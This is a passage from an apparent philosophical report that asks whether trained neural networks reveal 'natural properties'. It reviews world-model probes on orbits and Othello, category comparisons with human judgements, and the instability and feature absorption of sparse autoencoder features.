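For *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded the bodies' positions at regular intervals. They trained a transformer with 109 million weights to predict the next positions. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than the error from assuming that every planet stays where it is.

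Accurate prediction doesn't show that a network uses Newton's quantities. Johannes Kepler predicted orbits well using the rule that planets move in ellipses, decades before Newton explained why they do. Vafa and colleagues therefore tested how the trained network generalised when it had to learn something new from a few examples.

Their method, the inductive-bias probe, is easiest to follow in one of their simpler cases. A counter starts on the first of five squares, and a network learns to predict sequences of moves (left, right or stay). "Right, right, left" and "right" both leave the counter on the second square, so a network that keeps track of the square should treat these sequences alike. The probe checks this as follows:

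1. Choose the states that the network is supposed to have learned, here the five squares.
2. Toss a coin for each square to label it 0 or 1, and give each sequence of moves the label of the square where it ends.
3. Train a copy of the network on a hundred labelled sequences, and record which labels it predicts for other sequences.
4. Repeat the labelling and training a hundred times, with new coin tosses each time.
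5. Compare the predictions for pairs of sequences.

The comparison gives two scores. If φ(x) is the state that sequence x leads to and m(x) is the predicted label, then

R-IB = probability that m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′)

D-IB = 1 − probability that m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)

R-IB is high if the network gives the same label to sequences with the same state. D-IB is high if it distinguishes between sequences with different states. Both scores are needed because a network that always predicts 0 has a perfect R-IB. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

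For orbits, the state is a list of masses, relative positions and relative velocities, and the labels are random weighted sums of those numbers. Because these states differ by degree, the experimenters compared the network with an "oracle", a simple model that is given the true state. Where the oracle's predictions for two orbits are close, the network's should be close too. But the network often made similar predictions for orbits in very different states, and different predictions for orbits in nearly the same state.

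This is close to a detector in this report's sense. It measures the simplicity prior a network has learned in training and compares it with a list of properties that someone else has reason to trust.

### Five laws of gravity

Vafa and colleagues then trained the network to predict the force on a planet, using about ten thousand simulated systems. They analyzed its predictions with symbolic regression, a computer search for a formula that fits the data. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to m₁m₂/r², where m₁ is the planet's mass, m₂ is the star's mass and r is the distance between them. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of predictions, and none of them was Newton's.

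| Sample | Formula for the force, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| 1 | (sin(1/sin(r − 0.24)) + 1.45) × 1/(1/r + m₂) |
| 2 | cos(cos(2.19 m₁)) |
| 3 | cos(sin(0.48/m₁)) |
| 4 | sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁) |
| 5 | cos(cos(exp(m₂))) |

Three of the five don't include distance. The search itself could find the right answer. When the experimenters replaced the network with a simple method that receives the true state and copies the forces from the two most similar known cases, the search found Newton's law all five times.

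Vafa and colleagues conclude that the network behaves as if it made up a different law for each sample. But a search for formulas will also return a different formula for each sample if the predictions follow no simple formula. The safer conclusion is that no simple law describes this network's predictions.

The data might explain part of the failure. In the main simulation, the planets did not pull on one another and the star hardly moved, so a heavy planet and a light one would follow the same orbit. The recorded positions therefore contain almost no information about a planet's mass. The force depends on that mass, which the oracle received directly.

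This can't be the whole explanation. In a test on our own solar system, Vafa and colleagues rescaled the forces so that the largest in each orbit was 1, which cancels the masses, and the predicted forces were still inaccurate. They also trained a network on pairs of bodies with comparable masses, whose orbits around each other should reveal both masses. The search then returned m₁/exp(r), which falls with distance but is not Newton's law.

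### Treating different boards alike

Results from the board game Othello suggest what networks learn instead. Networks trained on millions of games proposed legal moves more than 99% of the time, yet they scored low on the probe. They tended to treat different positions alike when those positions allowed the same moves. For the transformer, D-IB was 0.46 for pairs of positions with the same legal moves and 0.63 for other pairs.

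That is a reasonable way to sort boards if the only task is predicting the next move. So this failure counts mainly against using next-step prediction as the training task, which does little to make a model represent properties that matter for the game but rarely change the next move.

The probe is also partly at fault. By its measure, training on Othello games did not improve the transformer, since R-IB stayed at about 0.70 and D-IB fell from 0.84 to 0.62. But when the new task was to predict which colour had more pieces on the board, the trained transformer was right 95.6% of the time and an untrained one only 75.4%. The coin tosses may explain the conflict. They label boards arbitrarily, so D-IB falls whenever a network treats similar boards alike. Natural properties are supposed to make things similar, so a network that preferred them would have a lower D-IB. R-IB doesn't have this defect,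 and a mediocre R-IB is still evidence that something other than the board affects the predictions.

### Kepler's quantities or Newton's

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the orbit failure to how the network received its inputs. Vafa's group had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and given each bin its own list of numbers, random at first, so the network started with no information about which bins were neighbours. After training, the best linear readout (a weighted sum of the numbers in a list) accounted for only 86% of the variation in the bins' true positions, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clumps. A network can hardly compute an inverse-square law when it represents positions this roughly.

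Liu and colleagues fed the coordinates directly into the network and added random noise to the inputs during training, so that small errors would not build up and send planets into the sun. They also varied how many past positions the network could use. The table gives the share of the variation in each kind of quantity that the best linear readout explained.

| Past positions available | Force | Shape of the ellipse | Accuracy of long-range prediction |
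|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 99.9% | about 90% | lower |
| 100 | about 90% | 99.8% | higher |

With two positions the network computes Newton's quantities, and with a hundred it computes Kepler's. A little algebra shows why two positions favour force. For a short time step Δt,

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (Δt)²

The first two terms are trivial to compute from the inputs, so almost all the network has left to learn is the acceleration, which is the force divided by the planet's mass. With a hundred positions, the network can fit an ellipse to them and continue it. Fitting the ellipse also averages out noise.

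Although Liu and colleagues stress how little physics they built in, they chose a window of two positions because they knew that in Newton's theory the current position and velocity determine what happens next. Someone who didn't know this and kept the network with the best predictions would have chosen the long window and found Kepler's quantities. The simulations also used the same star throughout, so the network never had to account for mass.

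It is less clear whether the long-window network failed as a detector. The long axis of an ellipse determines a planet's energy per unit of mass, and the direction in which the ellipse points stays constant as long as only the star pulls on the planet. These are real physical quantities, not artificial ones like grue. Newton's quantities also apply to moons, to comets that pass close to Jupiter and to three stars circling one another, none of which follow fixed ellipses. But data made only of single planets on fixed ellipses do not favor Newton's quantities. The first explanation for the failure to find force is therefore the limited data, and the failure might disappear with more varied systems. It also shows that a detector's output can depend on an incidental setting such as the length of the input window.

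### Reading a network without retraining it

Vafa's probe trains a network further to test it, which may damage what the probe is meant to measure. *The Observer Effect in World Models* (Internò, Yamaguchi and colleagues, 2026) repeated the orbit experiment but left the network's weights unchanged and fitted only a linear readout of force. On 50 sets of orbits outside the range of the training data, the readout had a correlation of 0.91 with the true forces. A similar readout taken directly from the recorded positions reached 0.45, so much of the first readout's accuracy came from the network's representation. After full retraining on forces, the correlation was 0.05. Retraining also made speed and distance from the star harder to read from the network, but not mass.

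Internò and colleagues blame retraining data in which the star always had the same mass. This explanation fits the test on our own solar system, which has only one sun, but it doesn't seem to fit the test behind the five formulas, where the stars ranged from half to five times the sun's mass. Their own method did not recover all of Newton's law either. The formula they extracted was 1/r² plus a leftover function of distance and the star's mass, whereas in Newton's law the masses multiply 1/r².

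Retraining can also make a network look better than it is. Internò and colleagues tested networks that predicted a simulated supernova badly. A linear readout of the gas's internal energy was off by 140% on average. Retraining the whole network cut the error to 18%, presumably by teaching it something new.

But a linear readout can also mislead, because it can show that information about a property is present without showing that the system's predictions track that property correctly. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, describe a controlled example in which a program has to swing a pole upright on a moving cart. They gave the program perfect information about the current state and a noisy rule for predicting the next one. As they added noise, the program got worse at its task, but a linear readout still recovered the state perfectly.

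The opposite error also occurs. *What Can Latent World Models Know?* (2026) trained networks on a simulated robot finger pushing objects that looked identical but differed in mass, drag and stiffness. It reports that drag was hard to read linearly from the networks' internal states, although their forecasts of how far an object would glide depended systematically on it. Stiffness became readable only when the networks had to predict touch, and supplying touch as an input was not enough. Heavy use of linear readouts would therefore bias a detector towards whatever properties the training task required.

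Internò's readout shows that information about force is available in the orbit network, and Vafa's probe shows that the network does not rely on it when learning new tasks in the usual way. These findings are compatible, because a network can contain information without relying on it. A detector needs evidence that the network both contains a property and relies on it.

### Stating physics, applying it and being organised by it

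Vafa and colleagues also tested three of the strongest language models of mid-2025 (o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). They gave each model a planet's position at 450 moments and the strength of the force at ten of them, then asked it to fill in the missing numbers without telling it that they were forces. Most of the answers were poor, though any of these models could have stated Newton's law of gravitation on request.

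Models have improved a great deal since then, and a current one might recognise the pattern at once. That would show that it can apply Newton's law to an unlabelled problem, but not that its representation of orbits is organised around force, because it could have recalled the formula from a textbook. Its success would then be evidence only that physicists had found natural properties and written about them, which was already accepted. A detector that relied on asking language models could therefore be picking up what people have written rather than how the models represent the problem.

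Success at a physical task is no better as evidence. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider tested three recent designs for agents that learn to predict the effects of their own actions, on tasks as simple as swinging up a pendulum. They ran each agent's internal predictions forward and compared them with the internal states the agent formed from what actually happened. Agents trained on images could score well even when their predictions went wrong within a few steps. In one design, TD-MPC2, other parts of the system compensated for the bad predictions. When the experimenters removed those parts and planned with the predictions alone, scores fell sharply on two of the three tasks. In a version of TD-MPC2 trained on 30 tasks, prediction quality had no detectable correlation with scores.

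These failures count against using task performance as a detector. They also depend on the inputs. In the orbit experiment, agents that received positions and velocities as numbers predicted much better than agents that had to infer them from images, and velocity was especially hard to estimate. In networks trained on video, *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* finds that an object's speed can be read from the early layers, but its direction of motion can be read only from about the middle layers onwards. A detector that used a single layer could therefore rate speed as much more natural than direction.

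### Successful recoveries and what went into them

Some of these tests have clearly succeeded. IAIFI, an institute for research on physics and AI, describes transformers, a general-purpose design, that learned to predict oscillating systems such as a weight on a spring. Internally, the transformers computed the matrix exponential, a standard way to calculate the position and velocity at any later time from the present ones in a single step. The researchers supported this finding with two kinds of correlation and two kinds of intervention on the network, which is stronger evidence than a readout alone. However, the systems were among the simplest in physics, and no one has yet run the same check on harder ones.

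Networks that produced more impressive recoveries have usually been given more help. Vafa and colleagues cite Lemos and colleagues (2023), who did extract Newton's law of gravitation from a network trained on the movements of the solar system. That network had Newton's laws of motion built into its design, but it still had to learn the masses and how force falls with distance. The result is therefore evidence that training can recover those, but not that it can identify force and acceleration as the right quantities.

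Prior knowledge built into a method can also be hard to spot. Schmidt and Lipson (2009) reported that their program found laws in recordings of pendulums without prior knowledge of physics. Hillar and Sommer (2012) showed that its method of scoring formulas implicitly contained Newton's second law.

In *Deep Neural Networks, Architectural Constraints, and Scientific Representation*, Kieval argues that this kind of help is what entitles scientists to trust a network as a representation of the world. On this view, physicists who base a network's design on what they know about its subject have some reason to think its internal workings follow real structure. If they train a general-purpose network and then examine it, they learn mainly how the network works.

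This is a problem for a detector. A design with the right physics built in is the most likely to return natural properties, but only people who already have views about which properties are natural can build one. The problem isn't fatal, because we can discount what was built in and credit a network only with what it learned. Lemos's network still gets credit for the inverse-square law. Liu's gets rather less, since a window of two positions leaves little to learn except acceleration. No one has shown a general-purpose network, trained on varied data and chosen without knowing the answer, whose easiest properties are the ones in the laws. The failures so far don't prove that this is impossible, but they count against the hope that learning to predict will bring it about by itself.

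### Comparing word groups with human categories

Most properties that words stand for have no equation to check against. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (Shani, Soffer and colleagues, 2025) used human judgements instead. It combined three classic psychological studies from the 1970s, two by Eleanor Rosch and one by Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg, into a list of 1,049 items in 34 categories. People in those studies had rated how good an example each item was of its category. A robin is a typical bird, for instance, and a sticking plaster is a poor example of clothing.

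The models were more than 40 language models with up to 72 billion weights, along with two older systems, Word2Vec and GloVe, that give each word a fixed list of numbers. Shani and colleagues took each model's representations of the items and sorted them into groups with k-means, an algorithm that looks for groups whose members lie close together. They scored any way of grouping the items, whether a model's or a human one, by adding two quantities:

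score = [log₂ N − (1/N) Σ n log₂ n] + β × spread

N is the number of items, n is the number in a group, and the sum is over all groups. The part in square brackets is the number of bits of information an item's group gives about its identity. The spread is the average squared distance between an item's representation and the centre of its group, which stands for lost meaning. β was 1 in the main comparison. Lower scores are better.

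Suppose that a model represents four words by single numbers: robin 0, sparrow 1, saw 10 and hammer 11.

| Groups | Bits | Spread | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four together | 0 | 25.25 | 25.25 |
| Robin and sparrow; saw and hammer | 1 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Robin and saw; sparrow and hammer | 1 | 25 | 26 |
| Each word alone | 2 | 0 | 2 |

The score favours grouping the words into birds and tools, as it should. It resembles the sum used in minimum description length, except that one part is in squared distances instead of both being in bits. Multiplying all the model's numbers by ten doesn't change which words are close to each other, but it makes the spread a hundred times larger, and then putting each word in its own group gets the best score.

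The models' groups score better on this measure than the human categories, whatever the number of groups. Shani and colleagues conclude that language models compress more aggressively than people, who keep "inefficient" categories for the sake of richer meaning. The comparison can't support this conclusion, because k-means works by reducing the spread, and the spread is measured in the model's own representation. Human categories could be perfectly efficient by the similarities people perceive and still score worse. A test of the conclusion would have to measure the spread with human judgements of similarity as well.

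### Boundaries and typical members

The agreement on category boundaries doesn't depend on that score. Shani and colleagues compared the models' groups with the human ones on a scale where 1 means identical groups and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The average across models, using each model's best layer, was about 0.55. BERT, a 2018 model with 340 million weights, reached 0.60, matching or beating models a hundred times its size. The main text gives an average of about 0.45 for the first layer, before a model has taken any context into account, but an appendix that lists first-layer results for most of the models has none above 0.3, so the exact numbers need some caution.

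The large models did less well on typicality. Shani and colleagues measured how close the representation of each item, such as "robin", is to that of its category, such as "bird", and compared the resulting order with people's typicality ratings. For most of the large models, the correlation was below 0.2. Word2Vec, which dates from 2013, did better than nearly all of them, with correlations between 0.35 and 0.44. The layers that were best at separating categories were often worse at typicality. On one data set, BERT's correlation fell from 0.38 in the first layer to −0.12 in the layer that best separated the categories.

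This failure counts mainly against the probe. A model could store the fact that robins are typical birds in many ways besides the distance between two words, and it may retrieve that fact easily when asked. The large models learn to predict the next word, and that task doesn't require "robin" to lie near "bird" in a particular layer.

The training data affected the results on boundaries. When Shani and colleagues translated the list into Spanish, German, Italian and Russian, larger models agreed with the human categories better than smaller ones did, although size had made no such difference in English. They attributed this to how little text in those languages the models had learned from. The similarity between robins and sparrows doesn't depend on the language used to describe them, so a detector whose ranking got worse in translation would be measuring exposure to text as well as similarity.

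Shani and colleagues also compared 13 models' compression scores with their results on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and found no significant correlation. So they found no sign that models that compress categories better are more competent, which one might have expected if compact categories were the natural ones.

### Squashes and bats

A future model that matched the human data perfectly, for typical members as well as boundaries, would rank an orange as a much better example of a fruit than a squash, as Rosch's subjects did. Botanically, a squash is as much a fruit as an orange, and the human ranking reflects what people eat for dessert. Rosch's data also include the bat as a poor example of a bird. Bats are mammals, so a detector that tracked biological similarity should disagree with the data. Furniture is a harder case still, because chairs, lamps and rugs probably have little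 in common apart from what people do with them.

Agreement with human categories is therefore weak evidence of naturalness, and some disagreement would be welcome. Agreement is also not good evidence of eligibility, because eligibility is supposed to be independent of use, and these models learned almost everything they represent from how people use words. Word2Vec places "robin" near "sparrow" because the two words occur in similar sentences. It would also have placed the names of two grue-like categories together if people had used those names in similar sentences.

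The test would be more informative if it used networks that had never processed human language and items whose biological grouping differs from the one that suits human interests. If a network trained only on recordings of living animals grouped bats with mice and not with birds, speakers' habits could not explain the result. The choice of recordings still might, since footage of animals in flight could easily lead the network to group bats with birds instead.

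## Whether features found inside a network are its real units

In a network trained only on recordings of animals, being a mammal is a simple property if one feature responds to mammals and to nothing else, and a complicated one if it takes a combination of thirty features. We couldn't learn which it is just from finding that the network represents bats and mice similarly. Counting features is much like counting connectives in Lewis's definitions, with the network's features in place of the perfectly natural properties. The count means little unless those features are the network's own units and not products of the method that found them.

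The individual numbers in a representation may not be the network's real units, because a single number often varies with several unrelated things. This may be because networks represent more features than they have numbers, by using directions that overlap slightly. Researchers train a second network to find those directions.

### How a sparse autoencoder works

The second network, a sparse autoencoder, takes in the first network's activations, the list of numbers x that represents an input at one layer. It rebuilds x as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the standard form, to which some versions add a term that revives unused features:

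f(x) = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ S(f(x))

Here f(x) lists how strongly each feature is active. The function σ sets most of these strengths to zero and keeps the rest positive. Each column of W_dec is one feature's direction, and x̂ is the reconstruction of x. The first term of the loss is the squared distance between x and x̂, so minimizing it makes the reconstruction more accurate. The second term penalizes using many features, because S grows with the number or strength of the active ones, and λ sets the weight of this penalty. Without it, a dictionary with more directions than x has numbers could reconstruct x perfectly in infinitely many ways. A popular variant, TopK, drops the penalty and keeps only the k strongest features.

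After training, researchers look at the texts that activate a feature most and give it a label, such as "starts with S".

### Sparsity as a way of counting bits

The loss resembles the sum in minimum description length, with error on one side and brevity on the other. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, made the resemblance exact by imagining that someone has to send the activations to a friend. The sender transmits the dictionary once and then, for each token, a list of active features and their strengths. If a token activates L₀ of the D features in the dictionary, and each strength takes B bits, the cost per token is at most about

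L₀ × (B + log₂ D)

because log₂ D bits are enough to pick out one feature. Fewer active features make the message shorter, but a sparser code usually needs a bigger dictionary, and then each feature takes more bits to name. For GPT-2, a language model from 2019 that represents each token with 768 numbers at each layer, the formula gives these figures with B = 7.

| What the sender transmits | Active features | Dictionary size | Bits per token |
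|---|---|---|---|
| All 768 numbers | none | none | 5,376 |
| A typical sparse code | 65 | 25,000 | 1,405 |
| The index of the whole 128-token text | 1 | 50,257¹²⁸ | about 2,006 |

The comparison slightly favors the sparse code, which recovers only 93% of the variation in the activations, while the other two methods lose nothing. The totals also omit the bits needed to send the dictionary. At 8 bits a number, the dictionary with 25,000 features takes about 154 million bits, which is only 0.15 bits per token over a billion tokens, but nobody could send the dictionary in the last row.

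Ayonrinde and colleagues chose a dictionary size by training autoencoders of many sizes on images of handwritten digits, keeping those with the same error, and picking the one with the shortest description. Its features looked like pen strokes. Larger, sparser dictionaries contained nearly whole digits, and smaller ones contained dots and fragments. Strokes are a sensible way to divide up a digit, so in this case the shortest description matched human judgement.

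Counting bits also corrects a fault in counting active features. Suppose half the pictures in a set show something blue and half show a square. A dictionary could have two features, blue and square, or three: blue square, blue but not square, and square but not blue.

| Share of pictures with a blue square | Active features per picture, two-feature dictionary | Active features per picture, three-feature dictionary | Bits, two-feature dictionary | Bits, three-feature dictionary |
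|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1 | 0.75 | 2 | 2.43 |
| 45% | 1 | 0.55 | 2 | 1.57 |

The three-feature dictionary is always sparser, but it has the shorter description only when blue things are usually square. In that case, "blue square" merits its own feature, just as "glider" merited its own word. Whether it merits one therefore depends on the collection of pictures, whereas adding more blue squares to the collection does not make blue less natural.

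### "Starts with S", except for "short"

A sparse code can also favor a gerrymandered property over the plain one. Suppose that, of a thousand words, a hundred start with S, and ten of those are the word "short". The network represents the first letter of "short" and the word's identity as separate directions. The autoencoder can use one feature for each direction, or it can build the S direction into the feature for "short" and switch off the "starts with S" feature for that word.

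| Dictionary | First feature is active for | Second feature is active for | Total activations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 100 words that start with S | 10 cases of "short" | 110 |
| Gerrymandered | 90 words that start with S and aren't "short" | 10 cases of "short" | 100 |

Both dictionaries rebuild every word's activations perfectly, but the second is sparser, so training favours it. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues call this feature absorption in *A is for Absorption* (2024) and prove that it lowers the loss whenever one feature implies another. If p₁ is the probability that both features are present, p₂ the probability that only the general one is, and δ the degree of absorption from 0 to 1, the sparsity penalty is proportional to p₁(2 − δ) + p₂. The penalty therefore falls as δ rises, while the reconstruction error stays at zero.

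The example comes from a real dictionary for Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. One feature was active for most tokens that start with S but not for "short", though the model can spell "short". Instead, a feature for variants of the word "short" was active. Its direction contained about a fifth as much of the S direction as the main feature's did, but the feature was about five times as strongly active. When Chanin and colleagues removed the S component from this feature, switching the feature off no longer had a significant effect on the model's spelling. They found absorption in all of the hundreds of language-model dictionaries they tested, and more of it in larger and sparser ones.

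By Lewis's measure, "starts with S and is not 'short'" must be less natural than "starts with S", since it needs a longer definition. The autoencoder ranks them the other way round because its loss penalizes using a feature, however complicated that feature would be to define. The one-word theory of everything likewise counted as simple only because the difficulty of defining its one word was ignored.

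Counting bits doesn't reliably favor the plain dictionary over the gerrymandered one. If the sender encodes each feature separately, using the best code for that feature's frequency, the plain dictionary takes about 550 bits for the thousand words and the gerrymandered one takes 517. Ayonrinde and colleagues suggest arranging features in a tree, so that the sender encodes "short" only when "starts with S" is already active. The plain dictionary then takes 516 bits, one fewer than the gerrymandered one. But a code could equally use the fact that the two gerrymandered features are never active together, which brings that dictionary's total to 516 as well. Both dictionaries distinguish the same three kinds of word, so the best possible codes for them are equally long. Which dictionary looks simpler depends on the code, as it did with green and grue.

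### Dictionaries of different sizes

Absorption would matter less if a larger or better-chosen dictionary eventually reached a fixed list of features. Leask and colleagues tested whether this happens. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (its members don't break down into others).

To test completeness, they moved features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. If a feature made the smaller dictionary more accurate, it carried information that the smaller one had missed. In a GPT-2 dictionary of 1,536 features, 657 had no close counterpart in a dictionary of 768. One of these was a feature for the phrase "make sure". Other features in the larger dictionaries only split the smaller dictionaries' features into finer ones. Chanin and colleagues saw a harmless case of this splitting, in which "starts with L" became one feature for capital L and one for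 lowercase l.

To test whether features are atomic, Leask and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on another autoencoder's dictionary of 49,152 feature directions. The new autoencoder rebuilt each direction from about four of 2,304 more basic ones. The feature for Albert Einstein broke down into directions for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words that start with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the correct feature from five options 73% of the time.

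A feature can have parts and still be quite natural, as the property of being a water molecule is on Lewis's view. Finding parts therefore counts only against treating the features as primitives. A better reason to doubt their naturalness is that these parts don't define the features. The second autoencoder explained only about 55% of the variation in the features' directions, and the parts of the feature for the Android operating system included Californian cities. The decomposition seems to reflect what occurs together in text at least as much as what Android is.

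Leask and colleagues recommend trying sparse autoencoders of several sizes and choosing whichever suits the task. This is good engineering advice, but a ranking of properties that depends on the user's task can't be a ranking by naturalness.

### The same data and a different seed

Even with the size fixed, the features depend on chance. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of TopK autoencoders that differed only in their random starting weights. They matched the features of the two dictionaries as closely as possible and counted a pair as shared if the directions the features add had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7, an angle of about 46 degrees or less, and the weights that detect the features also matched. The 0.7 threshold is stricter than it sounds, because two random directions in a space of hundreds of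 dimensions are nearly always close to a right angle.

Two dictionaries for Pythia 160M, a small research model, shared 42% of their 32,768 features. For Llama 3 8B, a much larger model from Meta, only 30% of about 131,000 features were shared. With nine Pythia dictionaries instead of two, about 35% of the features still appeared in only one. Some of these were easy to interpret, such as one that responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its nearest counterpart in another dictionary responded to fragments of longer words.

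A larger study had less discouraging results. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2. Of the 16,384 features, 52% reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%. These figures aren't comparable with Paulo and Belrose's, because the matching rule was looser. The unstable features were rarer, and switching them off damaged the model's predictions less than switching off a quarter as many stable ones. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39% of the unstable features and 11% of the stable ones, and used the word "phrase" for 4% of the unstable features and 32% of the stable ones.

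Gerasimov and colleagues also found that the unstable features, taken together, filled much the same region of the representation in every run. They explain this with artificial data built from a hundred known directions, twenty of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other eighty almost perfectly in every run, but a feature from the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Any two different directions in a plane are enough to locate every point in it, just as F and "F if and only if G" carry the same information as F and G. Different runs can therefore recover the same plane with different axes, but a believer in natural properties needs to identify the axes as well as the plane.

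### One picture, two kinds of network

So far the fault could lie entirely with the autoencoder, but networks themselves can compute the same thing in very different ways. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that each draw a single picture. Each network takes a pixel's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returns a colour. One network, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing the ones they liked from fifteen variants at a time. Kumar and colleagues then used gradient descent to train a second network, with the same layout but random initial weights, to draw the same skull.

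The two pictures look identical. Because the input is just a position, each unit's output can also be shown as a picture. In the bred network, left-right symmetry appears early and persists, and separate units correspond to the eyes, nose and mouth. In the trained network, the units show irregular patches, and symmetry appears only in the output, after twelve layers. Changing one weight in the bred network can open the mouth or make the skull wink, while changing one in the trained network distorts the whole picture. Kumar and colleagues call the trained network's representation fractured, because it handles one regularity in several separate pieces, and entangled, because changes to one thing disturb others. They call the bred network's representation unified and factored.

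These two networks drew the same skull, so a detector that used only their outputs would rank properties the same way for both. One that used their internal representations would rate symmetry as simple for the first network and complicated for the second.

The trained network may also have tidy features, along directions that don't line up with its units. Kumar and colleagues looked for them with a standard method for finding better axes, and also changed the weights in random directions, which doesn't depend on any choice of axes. They found disorder in both tests. This is decent evidence for a few small networks. Their case that large language models have the same problem is weaker, because it relies on odd failures, such as GPT-3 adding up pencils and pens correctly but not chickens and ducks. GPT-4 no longer made that mistake. More varied training examples may unify a representation,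 or may only make its fractures harder to detect.

The bred network isn't a neutral standard either, because Picbreeder's visitors chose its ancestors, and Kumar and colleagues point out that people are drawn to symmetry. Its tidy units could reflect the structure of skulls or the taste of the people who bred it. Kumar and colleagues also distinguish a good representation from a short one. The shortest network that draws a motionless skull doesn't need a separate control for the jaw, even though the jaw is a better unit than most.

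Two follow-ups suggest that a network's internal organisation has real effects and that ordinary training can improve it. In *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting*, Lehman and Stanley (2026) repeatedly retrained networks on part of their input range. Networks with unified representations kept far more of what they had learned about the rest, provided the new task suited their organisation. In *Are UFOs Real?*, Sheppard, Albalak and colleagues (2026) added a second network that rewards the first for having internal patterns that are easy to compress. On division modulo 97, a task where networks typically memorise the training examples long before they can solve new ones, this cut the training needed to solve new ones about twelvefold.

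But unity doesn't single out one representation. Lehman and Stanley give the example of a network trained on a V-shaped function, y = |x|, only between −1 and 1. An endless zigzag fits the same data. A network could represent either function in a perfectly unified way, but at x = 1.5 the V gives 1.5 and the zigzag gives 0.5. Lehman and Stanley think the best choice may depend on what the experimenter has in mind, or that there may be no best choice. This is the same problem as green and grue, with the edge of the data in place of the time t.

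### What more consistent features would prove

Several newer methods make dictionaries from different runs agree more closely. In *Enforcing Orderedness in SAEs to Improve Feature Consistency*, Wang, Quach and colleagues (2025) trained features in a fixed order, so that the first few reconstruct as much of the network's activity as possible. On artificial data, the average similarity between matched features from different runs rose from 0.57 to 0.66. On Gemma 2 2B, only the leading features became more stable, and overall stability was lower than with an earlier method. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the features of many runs, kept those that recurred most often and retrained briefly. The resulting dictionaries were more stable than ordinary ones and nearly as accurate.

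A stable dictionary isn't enough, though, because it can describe the same input in two ways. Suppose it has directions for one step east, one step north, and one diagonal step that combines the two. Three steps east and one north then lead to the same point as two steps east and one diagonal step. Both descriptions use two features, but only the first includes north. In *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders*, Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello (2026) prove that this kind of ambiguity can remain even when every run learns the same dictionary, and they modify the autoencoder to reduce it. Known mathematical conditions rule the ambiguity out, chiefly that the directions not overlap too much. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes heavy overlap as probably unavoidable in large language models.

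Nelson and colleagues call agreement between runs a prerequisite for finding any true features, which seems right. If two runs return different lists of features, at least one list is wrong or incomplete. But agreement doesn't show that the features are true. Absorption lowers the loss in every run, so a perfectly consistent method could return "starts with S, except for 'short'" every time. A rule that has nothing to do with naturalness can also make a method consistent. Wang and colleagues prove that their method recovers the true features in order, but the proof assumes that the order is by frequency. In their artificial data, where the true features are known, one of the older methods was slightly less consistent across runs than the standard autoencoder (0.54 against 0.57), but its features matched the true ones slightly better (0.50 against 0.48).

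A feature's stability across dictionaries still helps to distinguish what a network has learned from what an autoencoder can find in noise, which a readable label does not. Gerasimov and colleagues ran the same procedure on a copy of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatic descriptions of its features could still score well, but hardly any of the features were stable. However, all the stable features in the main experiment came from one trained copy of GPT-2. A feature that appears in all 96 dictionaries could be a peculiarity of that copy, and training more autoencoders on the same network could not reveal this.

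## What agreement between separately trained models shows

If a feature is peculiar to one copy of GPT-2, a network with different starting weights or training data probably won't have it, so the obvious next test is to compare separate networks. There is also a philosophical reason to think this test might find natural properties. If natural properties are easy to refer to in Dorr and Hawthorne's sense, meaning that somebody refers to them in a large share of physically possible worlds, then beings who have never been in contact should often come to think about them independently.

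Vague words complicate this measure. "Bald" doesn't settle exactly how much hair a bald person can have, so it loosely picks out many slightly different hair patterns. Communities with a word like "bald" are probably far more common than communities with advanced physics. If loose reference counted, any of those hair patterns might be easier to refer to than the property of being an electron. Dorr and Hawthorne therefore mostly count determinate reference, where a word picks out exactly one property. Physics may be rare, but it may also be the usual way to achieve that precision. Features in networks are more like "bald", since they respond strongly to some inputs and weakly to others, with no sharp boundary.

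On Lewis's theory, how easy a property is to refer to depends less on how natural it is than on how much more natural it is than the alternatives. An exact mass, for example, has countless close alternatives that are just as natural, and hardly any community's usage would favour one over the rest. So if separate networks fail to agree on a property, that is only weak evidence against its naturalness. Their agreement could be stronger evidence that the property is natural, provided that they don't agree just as readily on unnatural properties.

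### Counting shared neighbours

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known claim about agreement between networks. It proposes that networks with different designs, training tasks and types of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only the shadows of real things. On the hypothesis, photographs and sentences are like those shadows, and networks increasingly recover the reality that produces them.

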